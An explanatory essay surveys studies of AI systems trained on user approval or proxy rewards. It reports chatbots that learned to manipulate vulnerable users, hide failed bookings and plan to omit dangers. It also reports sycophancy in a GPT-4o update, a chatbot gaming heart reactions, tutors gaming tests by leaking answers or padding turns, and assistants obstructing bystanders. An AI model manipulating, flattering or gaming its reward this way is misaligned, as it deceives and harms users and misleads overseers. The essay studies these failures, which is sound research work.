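The researchers then ran two standard tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and one of toxic language. After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot's sycophancy scores fell from 0.14 and 0.31 to 0.13 and 0.30, and its toxicity score fell from 0.12 to 0.10. Lower is better, so by these tests it had slightly improved. The test questions contain none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. The researchers think that rerunning the tests with each user's memory attached would catch some of the behaviour, but probably not all of it.

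The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it, but this did little to reduce the harm. In therapy conversations it even made the problem harder to detect, because the chatbot kept encouraging harmful behaviour while its toxicity score fell to 0.04 and its sycophancy scores fell to 0.06 and 0.24.

The other safeguard was a veto, in which a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often reduced the harm, but no version the team tried worked well in every setting, and the veto failed in different ways in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. The researchers suspect that the chatbot extrapolated. If slightly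 worse but acceptable replies consistently get higher ratings than slightly better ones, the chatbot may learn to give replies worse than any it trained on. That would be hard to fix because no single training example would be bad enough to remove.

In booking help, the veto stopped false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking when the tool failed. One user wanted a pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. When the booking failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A user who no longer wants the pass has no reason to complain about the failed booking. The veto model often let such replies through, although its instructions warned about hidden errors.

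The team also had the chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and often included a plan to avoid mentioning the dangers. It did so even for a user whose notes recorded that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. It is unclear whether this meets definitions of manipulation that require intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer.

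The experiment shows that a simple training method can teach a chatbot to manipulate users when manipulation earns approval, even if the model had already learned to avoid it. The chatbot can also learn to target only the users on whom manipulation works. The experiment doesn't show how often manipulation would earn approval from real users. The simulated users followed prompts written to make their feedback gameable, the booking tool never worked, and the harmful actions reliably turned out to be enjoyable. The researchers reply that a small minority of such users is enough for a chatbot to learn manipulation, and such a minority plausibly exists. They also expected longer conversations to make manipulation worse, but runs of up to ten turns were too unstable to show this.

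### The chatbot that kept saying goodbye

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used ratings from real users in a study at Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model on a million replies from the company's chatbot to predict which would get a heart, or "Love" reaction, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was zero in one, moderate in another and heavy in the third. Users were randomly assigned to a version, and each version answered at least a million messages.

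| | No heart reward | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model had learned only that goodbyes and pleasant conversations go together, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, although doing so does not make a conversation pleasant. In one example, a user greets it, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. With the heavy weight, it sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

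Here the score rose without any improvement in the target state. The reward model scored a farewell in reply to "hello" higher than a normal greeting, though it is hard to see how the farewell could leave anyone more satisfied. The chatbot needed only an easily copied pattern that went with satisfaction in the data, and did not have to deceive anyone or work out a user's weaknesses.

The goodbyes explain little of the 28%, however. If messages with "bye" stayed twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

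Some of those users may well have enjoyed the conversations more. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with loyalty. When the share of hearts in a person's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. But users gave those hearts before anyone trained a model to collect them, and training can break the correlation, as it did with "bye". The company limited the problem by reducing the weight on hearts, which worked because people had read the replies and noticed the goodbyes, but they could have missed a change that looked less odd.

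### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

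The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It believes the ratings probably added to this effect, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

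Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had also tried the model with a small number of users, comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it launched the model. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started the full withdrawal on Monday.

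This is weaker evidence about causes than Meta's experiment, in which the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the signal caused. It is clearer why the release check failed. A model that has learned to win approval will look better in a trial that measures approval, and OpenAI gave the trial results more weight than the concerns of the only people who had noticed a problem. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

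### How strongly approval favours agreement

Anderson and colleagues call sycophancy a predictable result of training on preferences that reward affirmation. An earlier study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), supports part of this claim. It reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. Sycophantic replies also made people trust the model more, so their feedback could reinforce the sycophancy.

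The link between preferences and flattery is weaker than this suggests, though. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human judgements about chatbot replies. The preferred reply was the more agreeable one more often than it was the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right, and agreeing in those cases is not sycophancy.

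The results were less reassuring when users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages, the difference in favour of agreement was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, whose creators recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the difference was slightly negative. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena has the votes most like a user's thumbs-up, so training on users' own reactions may carry more of this risk than training on annotators' judgements. But the collections differ in many other ways, and this is one comparison among several.

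Williams and colleagues had to train their model before it used notes about people against them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that existing chatbots can adapt to a person without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### What users approved of in real conversations

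Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for related patterns in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The definition concerns how someone sees and handles their situation, not how many options they have. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they own a GPS receiver has lost a skill but is not disempowered in this sense.

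A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had Claude models grade each conversation, from none to severe, on three risks: that the chatbot would distort the user's beliefs, that the user would hand over moral judgements to it, and that the user would hand over decisions and actions that depend on their values. In one severe pattern, the chatbot confirmed a user's elaborate theory that people were conspiring against them. In another, it repeatedly wrote messages for a user to send to a romantic interest, and the user apparently sent them word for word.

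Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. If there were 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 would involve severe distortion of beliefs. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% on software development. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, and consider these figures lower bounds because people may never return to tell the chatbot what happened.

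Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this held for all three kinds. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users had taken on a false belief still got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Those in which users had acted against their values, or adopted judgements that were not their own, got a much lower share, probably because the researchers often identified these cases by the users' regret. Thumbs-down ratings can warn a developer about harm that users notice, but users who don't realise a belief is false have no reason to report it.

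These correlations don't show that users liked the conversations *because* of the disempowering parts. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that challenged them. Most people never rate anything, and those who do may not be typical. The users in these conversations also usually asked for the validation, verdicts or scripts that the chatbot gave them. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. But on this data, a developer who rewarded Claude for thumbs-up ratings would be rewarding such conversations more than average ones.

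Companies do not usually train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 situations that invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger samples. Choosing from more replies made the selected ones neither much more nor much less disempowering. The preference model therefore did not share the users' lean towards disempowering replies, but training on it would have done little to stop a chatbot that already gave them.

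## A tutor rewarded for what its student understands

A tutor's job is to leave students able to do something they could not do before. A test can check this without asking whether they liked the lesson, so praise and agreement don't earn the tutor any reward by themselves. The target state is understanding, measured by how often the student answers correctly afterwards. Good teaching raises this score, but so may telling the student the answer before the test or, with a real child, making the child terrified of failing.

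Researchers have begun to train tutors on such tests, with language models as the students.

### Testing the student on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to teach maths to another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only about 25% of the student's unaided attempts were correct. Tutor and student discussed a problem for up to 16 turns. The student then wrote eight full solutions to the same problem, with the conversation still in its context, and the share of correct solutions became the tutor's basic reward.

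The researchers expected the tutor to give answers away, so they had a third model read each conversation and reject it if the tutor revealed too much or lectured the student. The main part of the reward was

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda x$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of correct solutions, $x$ is 1 for a rejected conversation and 0 for an accepted one, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that the researchers choose.

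Suppose that good teaching would get the student to 0.6 on some problem and that telling it the answer would get it to 1. Teaching earns 0.6 and telling earns $1 - \lambda$, so telling pays unless the penalty is at least 0.4. On a harder problem, where teaching would only get the student to 0.3, the penalty has to be at least 0.7. The researchers trained a separate tutor for each of several penalties:

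| Tutor | Rise in correct solutions (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Penalty 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The tutor's instructions said never to reveal the answer. Without a penalty, training still tripled how often it did, because revealing the answer increased the reward and the instructions had no effect on the reward. Even this tutor did not get its student close to 100%, probably because the tutor itself was often wrong. The model it started from could solve only 66% of the problems.

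Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching. But some of the success lost under higher penalties was probably copying, since a student who can still read the tutor's answer may succeed without learning anything. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test of learning would be given later and require the student to apply the lesson elsewhere.

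The model that read the conversations had no instruction to check the tutor's maths. In one problem, someone presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the square key and gets 9, and the student has to work out what the correct key would have given. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. In a conversation that the paper presents as an example of good guidance, the tutor leads the student to the wrong answer, 81, and congratulates it on figuring this out on its own. The tutor had stated that answer just before telling the student that it wasn't giving the answer away. In the paper's example of bad teaching on the same problem, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, does all the work for the student but gets the correct answer.

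### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) changed the test so that giving away the answer would no longer help. The title is a term from educational research for the problem that students get stuck with too little help but learn nothing with too much, because the teacher has done the work. The student is again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A lesson doesn't change the model itself, so what it "understands" afterwards is whatever the text in its context enables it to do.

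Each lesson is about one problem, and the test uses a variant that needs the same method. For example, the lesson may ask for the value of $m^2 - 2m + 1$ when $m$ is a root of $x^2 - 2x - 7 = 0$. The answer is 8, because $m^2 - 2m = 7$. The variant asks for $r^2 - 5r + 10$ when $r$ is a root of $x^2 - 5x - 4 = 0$, and the answer is 14. A student who understood the method can reuse it on the variant, where memorising "8" doesn't help. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the variants and kept 8,671 pairs of problems.

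Before any lesson, the student attempts the variant 16 times, and the share of correct answers is its pre-test score, $p_{\text{pre}}$. The tutor sees neither the variant nor the score, and it can't lower the score to make its teaching look better, because the pre-test comes before the lesson. After the lesson, the student attempts the variant another 16 times, which gives $p_{\text{post}}$. This time the student can see the conversation, but with "(hidden)" in place of everything the tutor said.

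The reward depends on the *normalised learning gain*, which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

A student that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 gains 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so $\Delta = 0.5$. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 also gives $\Delta = 0.5$, so the tutor gets as much reward for helping with hard problems as with easy ones. If the student gets worse, $\Delta$ is the change in score, with no division. A length penalty also reduces positive gains when the tutor's messages or hidden reasoning run too long.

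The formula does not by itself prevent cheating. If the researchers applied it to the 2025 test, a tutor that gave away the answer could take its student from 0.2 to 1, for a gain of 1.0. A tutor that taught honestly and got the student to 0.6 would earn half as much. Macina and colleagues therefore added two *gates*, conditions that a conversation must meet before the gain counts. If it fails either one, the reward is −0.2 whatever the student's score, so giving away the answer would earn −0.2 instead of 1.0.

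A language model applies the gates, with three votes on each:

- **No handed-over solutions.** The tutor fails if it states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole solution so that only arithmetic remains. Putting the hint as a question is no excuse: "what do you get when you factor out x?" tells the student to factor out x.
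- **No false statements.** The tutor fails if it gets the maths wrong, corrects a step that was right, confirms one that was wrong, or leaves a student's mistake standing at the end.

The gate against false statements also rejects a tutor that gets the student to repeat its words. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, and the hidden-words test counted the repetition as the student's own notes. Other tutors filled the conversation with empty turns and were credited with what the student worked out unaided. The researchers found these tricks by reading conversations and having another model judge how much of the work the student had done.

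### What the safeguards changed

Macina and colleagues trained a small tutor, Qwen3.5-4B, with the full method, and then trained it again with one safeguard missing:

| Version | Learning gain | Solution handed over | Teaching score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 |
| Test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 3.18 |

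The 13% in the last row is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's turns were empty when they reached the student, and about 40% of its conversations ended early. The experiment also used only one training run for each version.

Removing the gates doubled the number of solutions the tutor handed over but hardly changed the learning gain. The new test rewarded neither giving answers away nor withholding them. The researchers conclude that training will not remove a behaviour unless it lowers the reward, and that a reward for learning gains alone cannot distinguish teaching from giving answers.

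Results from other tutors support this. An untrained Qwen3-14B gave away the solution in 98% of its conversations, and its students still gained 0.19. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it away in only 5%, and its students gained 0.21.

One probable reason is that the simulated student lacks the human trait that makes telling people how to do something a bad way to teach them. Educational research suggests that people remember what they work out far better than what they read. A language model that can see its own earlier messages can use a method equally well whether it worked the method out or copied it from the tutor. The gates therefore account for a fact about human learners that the test cannot detect with this student.

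The gates did not stop the leaks either. The 4B tutor still gave away the solution in 31% of conversations. A 27B tutor did so in 9%, the same as its rate before training. Measured leak rates also depend on the test. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked the solution in 29% of conversations, while Macina and colleagues put the figure for the same model at 93%. The two teams used different instructions and judges, and Macina and colleagues' newer rule against naming the method too early is much stricter.

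Training changed how the 27B tutor taught. In conversations based on real tutoring sessions, with a different simulated student, the share of its moves that gave explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%, and the share that supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. The gates penalise both. The tutor also asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often (21.8% of moves, up from 9.0%), although the reward has no term for this. This makes sense if only the student's own words are carried over into the test, because the tutor then gains by getting the student to write down its reasoning.

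A separate model trained to assess teaching rated the 27B tutor's replies above those of human teachers 89% of the time on one collection of dialogues, up from 82% before the tutor's training. Existing models could do as well as the trained tutor or better when their instructions included the scoring criteria. With the criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.92 for pushing students to think rigorously, against 0.67 for the trained tutor. Without them, Opus scored 0.48 and the tutor 0.44.

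Good teachers gradually withdraw their help and set students work to do alone, but the tutor stopped doing this entirely after training. Independent work helps students over many problems, and each lesson covered only one, so the reward never reflected that benefit. Students of a tutor trained this way could do well after each lesson but never learn to study without it. The tutor also rarely encouraged students, before or after training, because the reward did not depend on how they felt. Macina and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, and neither they nor Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested their tutors on real students.

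### Rewarding the teaching instead of the result

Developers can also reward a tutor for the quality of the lesson, without measuring the student's results. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade each complete conversation on eight qualities, including accuracy, not giving away the answer, guiding the student with questions, adapting to the student and emotional support. The tutor's reward combined these grades and included no test of what the student had learned.

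Their simulated student is more elaborate. For each problem, the simulator lists the pieces of knowledge it requires and which depend on others. It records which pieces the student has mastered and updates the record after each turn. It also gives the student traits such as attention and perseverance, so the student may go off topic or ask for help. The grader is given the mastery record, so it can judge whether a hint suited what the student knew at the time.

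After training, the tutor's score for not leaking the answer rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, and its score for getting students to reflect on their own thinking rose from 37.0 to 82.6. Its score for asking questions that suited the student rose much less. A different model gave these scores, but it graded the same eight qualities that the tutor had trained on. The scores therefore show that the tutor learned to teach in the way the graders rewarded, but they don't measure how much more the students understood.

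A reward for good teaching gives the tutor less reason to change the student by unexpected means. For example, a lesson that frightened the student into working would lose marks for emotional support. But this moves the problem to the grader, because the tutor now gains from anything the grader takes for good teaching. Someone also has to know in advance what good teaching looks like. Maths teachers can draw on centuries of practice, but there may be no established criteria for how an AI should explain a discovery nobody has taught before.

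### Explaining and manipulating use the same methods

Unlike maths problems, many of the things people might want an AI to explain have no answer key. Stuart Armstrong asked whether an AI could be allowed to explain things to people but forbidden to manipulate them, and concluded that there is no sharp boundary between explanation and manipulation.

An AI much more intelligent than you can't tell you everything, even with the best possible intentions. It has to choose what to stress and what to leave out, including some arguably relevant details, and a clever manipulator makes the same kinds of choices.

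Honesty doesn't separate them either, because an AI can tell people the whole truth and still manipulate them by choosing the order of the facts. People also want an explanation to help them understand, and a complete account may be too long to follow.

The one remaining difference is whether the person ends up understanding the situation better. Armstrong thought this would be very hard to measure. Even a perfect measure would give the AI particular mental states to aim for, which would amount to rewarding it for manipulating people.

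Armstrong did not think the situation was hopeless. Designers could still ban the most extreme practices, which would help most with AIs of limited ability. They could also try to give the AI values close to ours, so that it would have less reason to change our minds.

### The reply that teachers manage

A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's argument objected that, by its logic, every teacher would be a manipulator, since teachers aim to improve their students' understanding. Teachers also seem to measure understanding well enough.

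Armstrong answered that people disagree about teaching too. Some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination. Armstrong also observed that as people understand more, they tend to become more individualist and to care less about tradition and group identity. Armstrong welcomed those changes but thought that people with other values could reasonably object to them. On this view, anyone who calls a lesson "explanation" is relying on some values of their own.

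This answer is stronger for history or ethics than for fractions. Few parents mind what else changes when a child learns to add fractions, and an exam can show whether the child has learned. The original objection also counts against the claim that aiming at a mental state is already manipulation, since such influence may be harmless. But school exams work partly because teachers care about more than marks, and most would not terrify a child to raise one. An AI trained only on the mark would therefore need a much better measure of what the child understands.

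The same participant suggested borrowing a rule from computer security, where allowing only what is on an approved list is usually safer than allowing everything except what is on a banned list. Designers might do better to define what counts as explaining and permit only that, instead of listing every kind of manipulation. The gates in *The Assistance Dilemma* instead prohibit specific things the tutor might do and permit everything else. This may be why new tricks kept appearing, such as getting the student to repeat the answer.

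In one version of the approved-list idea, the AI chooses facts by how useful they would be to the listener, given a model of what the listener currently believes and wants. The AI would then not aim for any particular state of mind. It would also gain nothing from a "fact" that made the listener press a button marked "very interesting", because it would score facts with the model, not the button. Armstrong agreed that explanation could probably be defined, but was not confident that anyone could define explanation *without manipulation*.

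### Better beliefs and a worse choice

Another participant gave an example in which accurate information harms the person who receives it. A learner has to choose between two options, and expects A to return 1 and B to return 2. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. The learner overestimates both but ranks them correctly, and so chooses the better option, B.

Now someone shows the learner many accurate results for option B and none for option A:

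| | Option A | Option B | Learner chooses | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1/2 | 2/3 | | |
| Belief before | 1 | 2 | B | 2/3 |
| Belief after | 1 | 2/3 | A | 1/2 |

Everything the learner saw was true. Their belief about B is now correct, and their belief about A is no worse than before. But A now looks better, so they choose it and lose 1/6 on average. The participant thought that doing this to someone on purpose should count as manipulation.

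It takes surprisingly little evidence. In the original example, the learner's uncertainty about each option has a variance of 1. Suppose that single results vary by the same amount around the true value. After $n$ results for B that average 2/3, the learner's estimate of B is

$$\frac{2 + \tfrac{2}{3}n}{1 + n}$$

This equals 1 when $n = 3$, so the fourth result tips the choice towards A.

An AI might do this without any wish to mislead. Suppose it is rewarded for making the learner's beliefs more accurate and has time to teach only one option. It teaches B, because that removes an error of 4/3, while teaching A would remove an error of only 1/2. But learning about B leads the learner to switch from B to A, which is the worse option. If the AI had taught A instead, the learner would have expected 1/2 from A and 2 from B, and would have kept choosing B.

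Choosing facts by their usefulness to the listener does not solve the problem if the AI judges usefulness by the listener's own beliefs. The learner would welcome more results for B, since they could switch if B turned out to be worse than A. Judged by the learner's beliefs, free information that they can ignore never has a negative expected value. Only someone who already knows the true returns can see that this evidence will mislead the learner.

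The harm may be short-lived if the learner can choose again. After a few disappointing results from A, they would lower their estimate of A and go back to B. They could not correct the choice of an operation or a house this way, because they would make it only once.

An examiner could catch the problem by testing the learner's choice as well as their beliefs. This is easy when the returns are in money and everyone wants more of it. But when someone is choosing a career or a religion, the examiner has to decide which choice is better for them. A test that covered both options equally would avoid that judgement, but someone would still have to decide which options and facts to include.

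### Whether a good explainer must care what we believe

If the danger comes from giving an AI a stake in people's beliefs, designers could try to build one that provides relevant information and is indifferent to what people conclude from it. Steven Byrnes considers this idea but ends up rejecting it in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, as part of a search for safe motives for AI that works somewhat like a human brain. Byrnes does see much in its favor, partly because it fits people's ordinary sense of manipulation, which Byrnes traces to intuitions about free will.

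Byrnes thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to work out true and important things, especially about how to make AI safe, and explain them to people. To explain something new and counterintuitive, a good explainer notices where the listener is confused, tries a better example and checks again. This effort is aimed at the listener's state of mind, so an AI that didn't care whether anyone understood would have no reason to make it, he argues, and would produce either plausible rubbish or something incomprehensible. Byrnes would rather have an AI like a "disagreeable nerd" who keeps looking for ways to set people straight. Because beliefs and desires are entangled, an AI that influences what people believe will also affect what they want.

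The tutoring experiments partly support this argument. Macina and colleagues' tutor learned to draw out students' reasoning when its reward depended on what they could do afterwards. But Chang and colleagues' tutor also improved, according to its graders, with no reward for the student's results. An AI can apparently learn the habits of a good explainer without being directly rewarded for explanations that work. However, both tutors taught well-known maths, while Byrnes's claim is about ideas that are new and hard to accept, and good habits may not be enough to explain those.

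The best reply, from a commenter on Byrnes's post, separates understanding an argument from agreeing with it. The AI would aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments it had found, but not to reach any particular verdict. If it discovered a powerful argument that an AI system was dangerous, it would work hard to make the argument clear. If people understood the argument and still dismissed it because of some prior belief, the AI would not look for a way to persuade them despite that belief.

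This keeps most of what Byrnes wants, since the AI still has a reason to notice confusion and try again. It also suggests a test much like the one for maths students. After the conversation, and without being able to look back at it, the person would have to apply the argument to a new case or say what evidence would count against it. Their mark would not depend on whether they accepted the conclusion, so the AI would gain nothing by pushing them towards agreement, unless people who agree also do better on the test.

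The reply does not specify which arguments the AI should explain. A person could fully understand three arguments for a policy, and pass a test on them, without ever hearing the one against it. Similarly, in the two-option example, the learner understood the evidence about B perfectly and was harmed by hearing nothing about A. The AI would need a further rule about what to cover, and that rule can't be to cover everything, for the reason Armstrong gave.

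A second commenter would allow an AI to influence beliefs only in approved and mostly short-sighted ways. If people asked it a question, it could help them understand the answer, but it would not plan around what they might do as a result. For example, an AI helping a company write rules for future models could explain the considerations relevant to a rule. If it thought a rule was a mistake, it could leave a note with its reasons, but it could not choose its framing to get a different rule. The commenter accepts that some explanations would be worse, as Byrnes fears, but thinks that answering requested questions in this way would provide most of the benefit.

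This approach would stop an AI from steering people towards a distant goal, but not from misleading them when answering a single question. Another commenter pointed out that Byrnes's disagreeable nerd closely resembles a sincere conspiracy theorist, who also notices where listeners are unconvinced and patiently tries to help them understand. The two differ mainly in whether what they teach is true. Macina and colleagues could check a tutor's statements because their problems came with answers. When people ask an AI to explain something that only the AI has worked out, they have no known answer to check the explanation against.

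## An assistant that maximises a person's options

A maths tutor can check its work against an answer key, but an assistant meant to make its owner more independent has no such key for how the owner should live. It could avoid needing one by leaving the owner's wishes out of its goal. It would instead increase what the owner is able to bring about, and let them choose what to do with that ability. The target state is then autonomy, measured by *empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions can affect what happens next.

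### Counting options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), proposed empowerment as a general goal for animals and robots, to save designers from writing a new goal for each task. They treated an agent's actions as one end of a communication channel and what happens afterwards as the other. In the version that later researchers use for assistants, the far end of the channel is the state of the world a few steps later:

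$$\text{empowerment}(s_t) = \max_{p(a_t^n \mid s_t)} I(a_t^n;\, s_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, and $s_{t+n}$ is the state after them. The *mutual information* $I$ measures how much you could learn about the actions from that final state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Information theorists call this maximum the *channel capacity*.

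Suppose a person stands in a room with four exits that lead to four different places. Where they end up always reveals which exit they chose, so if they use each exit equally often, their empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If an assistant unlocks a door and they can now choose between eight places, their empowerment rises to 3 bits. The assistant has helped without guessing where they want to go. But having more possible outcomes doesn't increase empowerment unless the person can influence which one occurs. If every exit led to a random one of the eight places, where they ended up would reveal nothing about their choice, and their empowerment would be zero.

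### Training assistants to leave decisions to people

Channel capacity is hard to compute because it requires a search over every way of choosing whole sequences of actions. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on a substitute called *effective empowerment*. It uses the same mutual information, but calculates it from the choices the person actually makes instead of searching for the choices that would maximise it. Someone who could use any of eight exits but always takes the same one has a channel capacity of 3 bits and an effective empowerment of zero.

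In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. They cut a finished program at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of the code that followed, at different lengths. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch of that code whose probability stayed above a threshold, and to stop there. Mathematically, the effective empowerment of a piece of text can't exceed its unpredictability. Predictable code therefore gives the programmer little influence over the outcome, so the assistant may as well write it and let the programmer take over where there is a real choice to make.

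In simulations, another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With an assistant trained this way from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it solved more than twice as many problems as with the best alternative. Eighteen people then compared the trained assistant with an untrained version whose suggestions the researchers capped at 20 tokens. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% of the untrained version's, and deleted less of what they accepted.

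The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about half as long, so people may have liked it partly because it interrupted less. The study measured whether people liked and used the suggestions, but not whether they had more control over the finished program. The threshold also depends on how likely the code is, and likely code can still be important. For example, a programmer's most predictable line might contain a default they would have wanted to reconsider.

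### When one person's options cost another's

An assistant that gives its user more options can take options from someone else, for example by booking every good meeting room for a manager. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in small simulated worlds. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, and when one of them arrives, their goal moves elsewhere.

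The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. To measure the bystander's loss, they added up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less, and compared the total with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random:

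$$\text{loss} = J_B(\text{random assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

A positive number means that the trained assistant disempowered the bystander. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often this happened:

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
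| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ no more than chance would explain in the first two rows, but they differ greatly in the last two. An assistant helping the user towards a particular goal froze the bystander whenever the two came close. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the empowerment assistant already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them. A more powerful assistant was not always more harmful. The researchers suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help its user without getting in anyone's way.

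Some of the harm was obstruction. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave the box where it was because the user never needed that square. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline was an assistant that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

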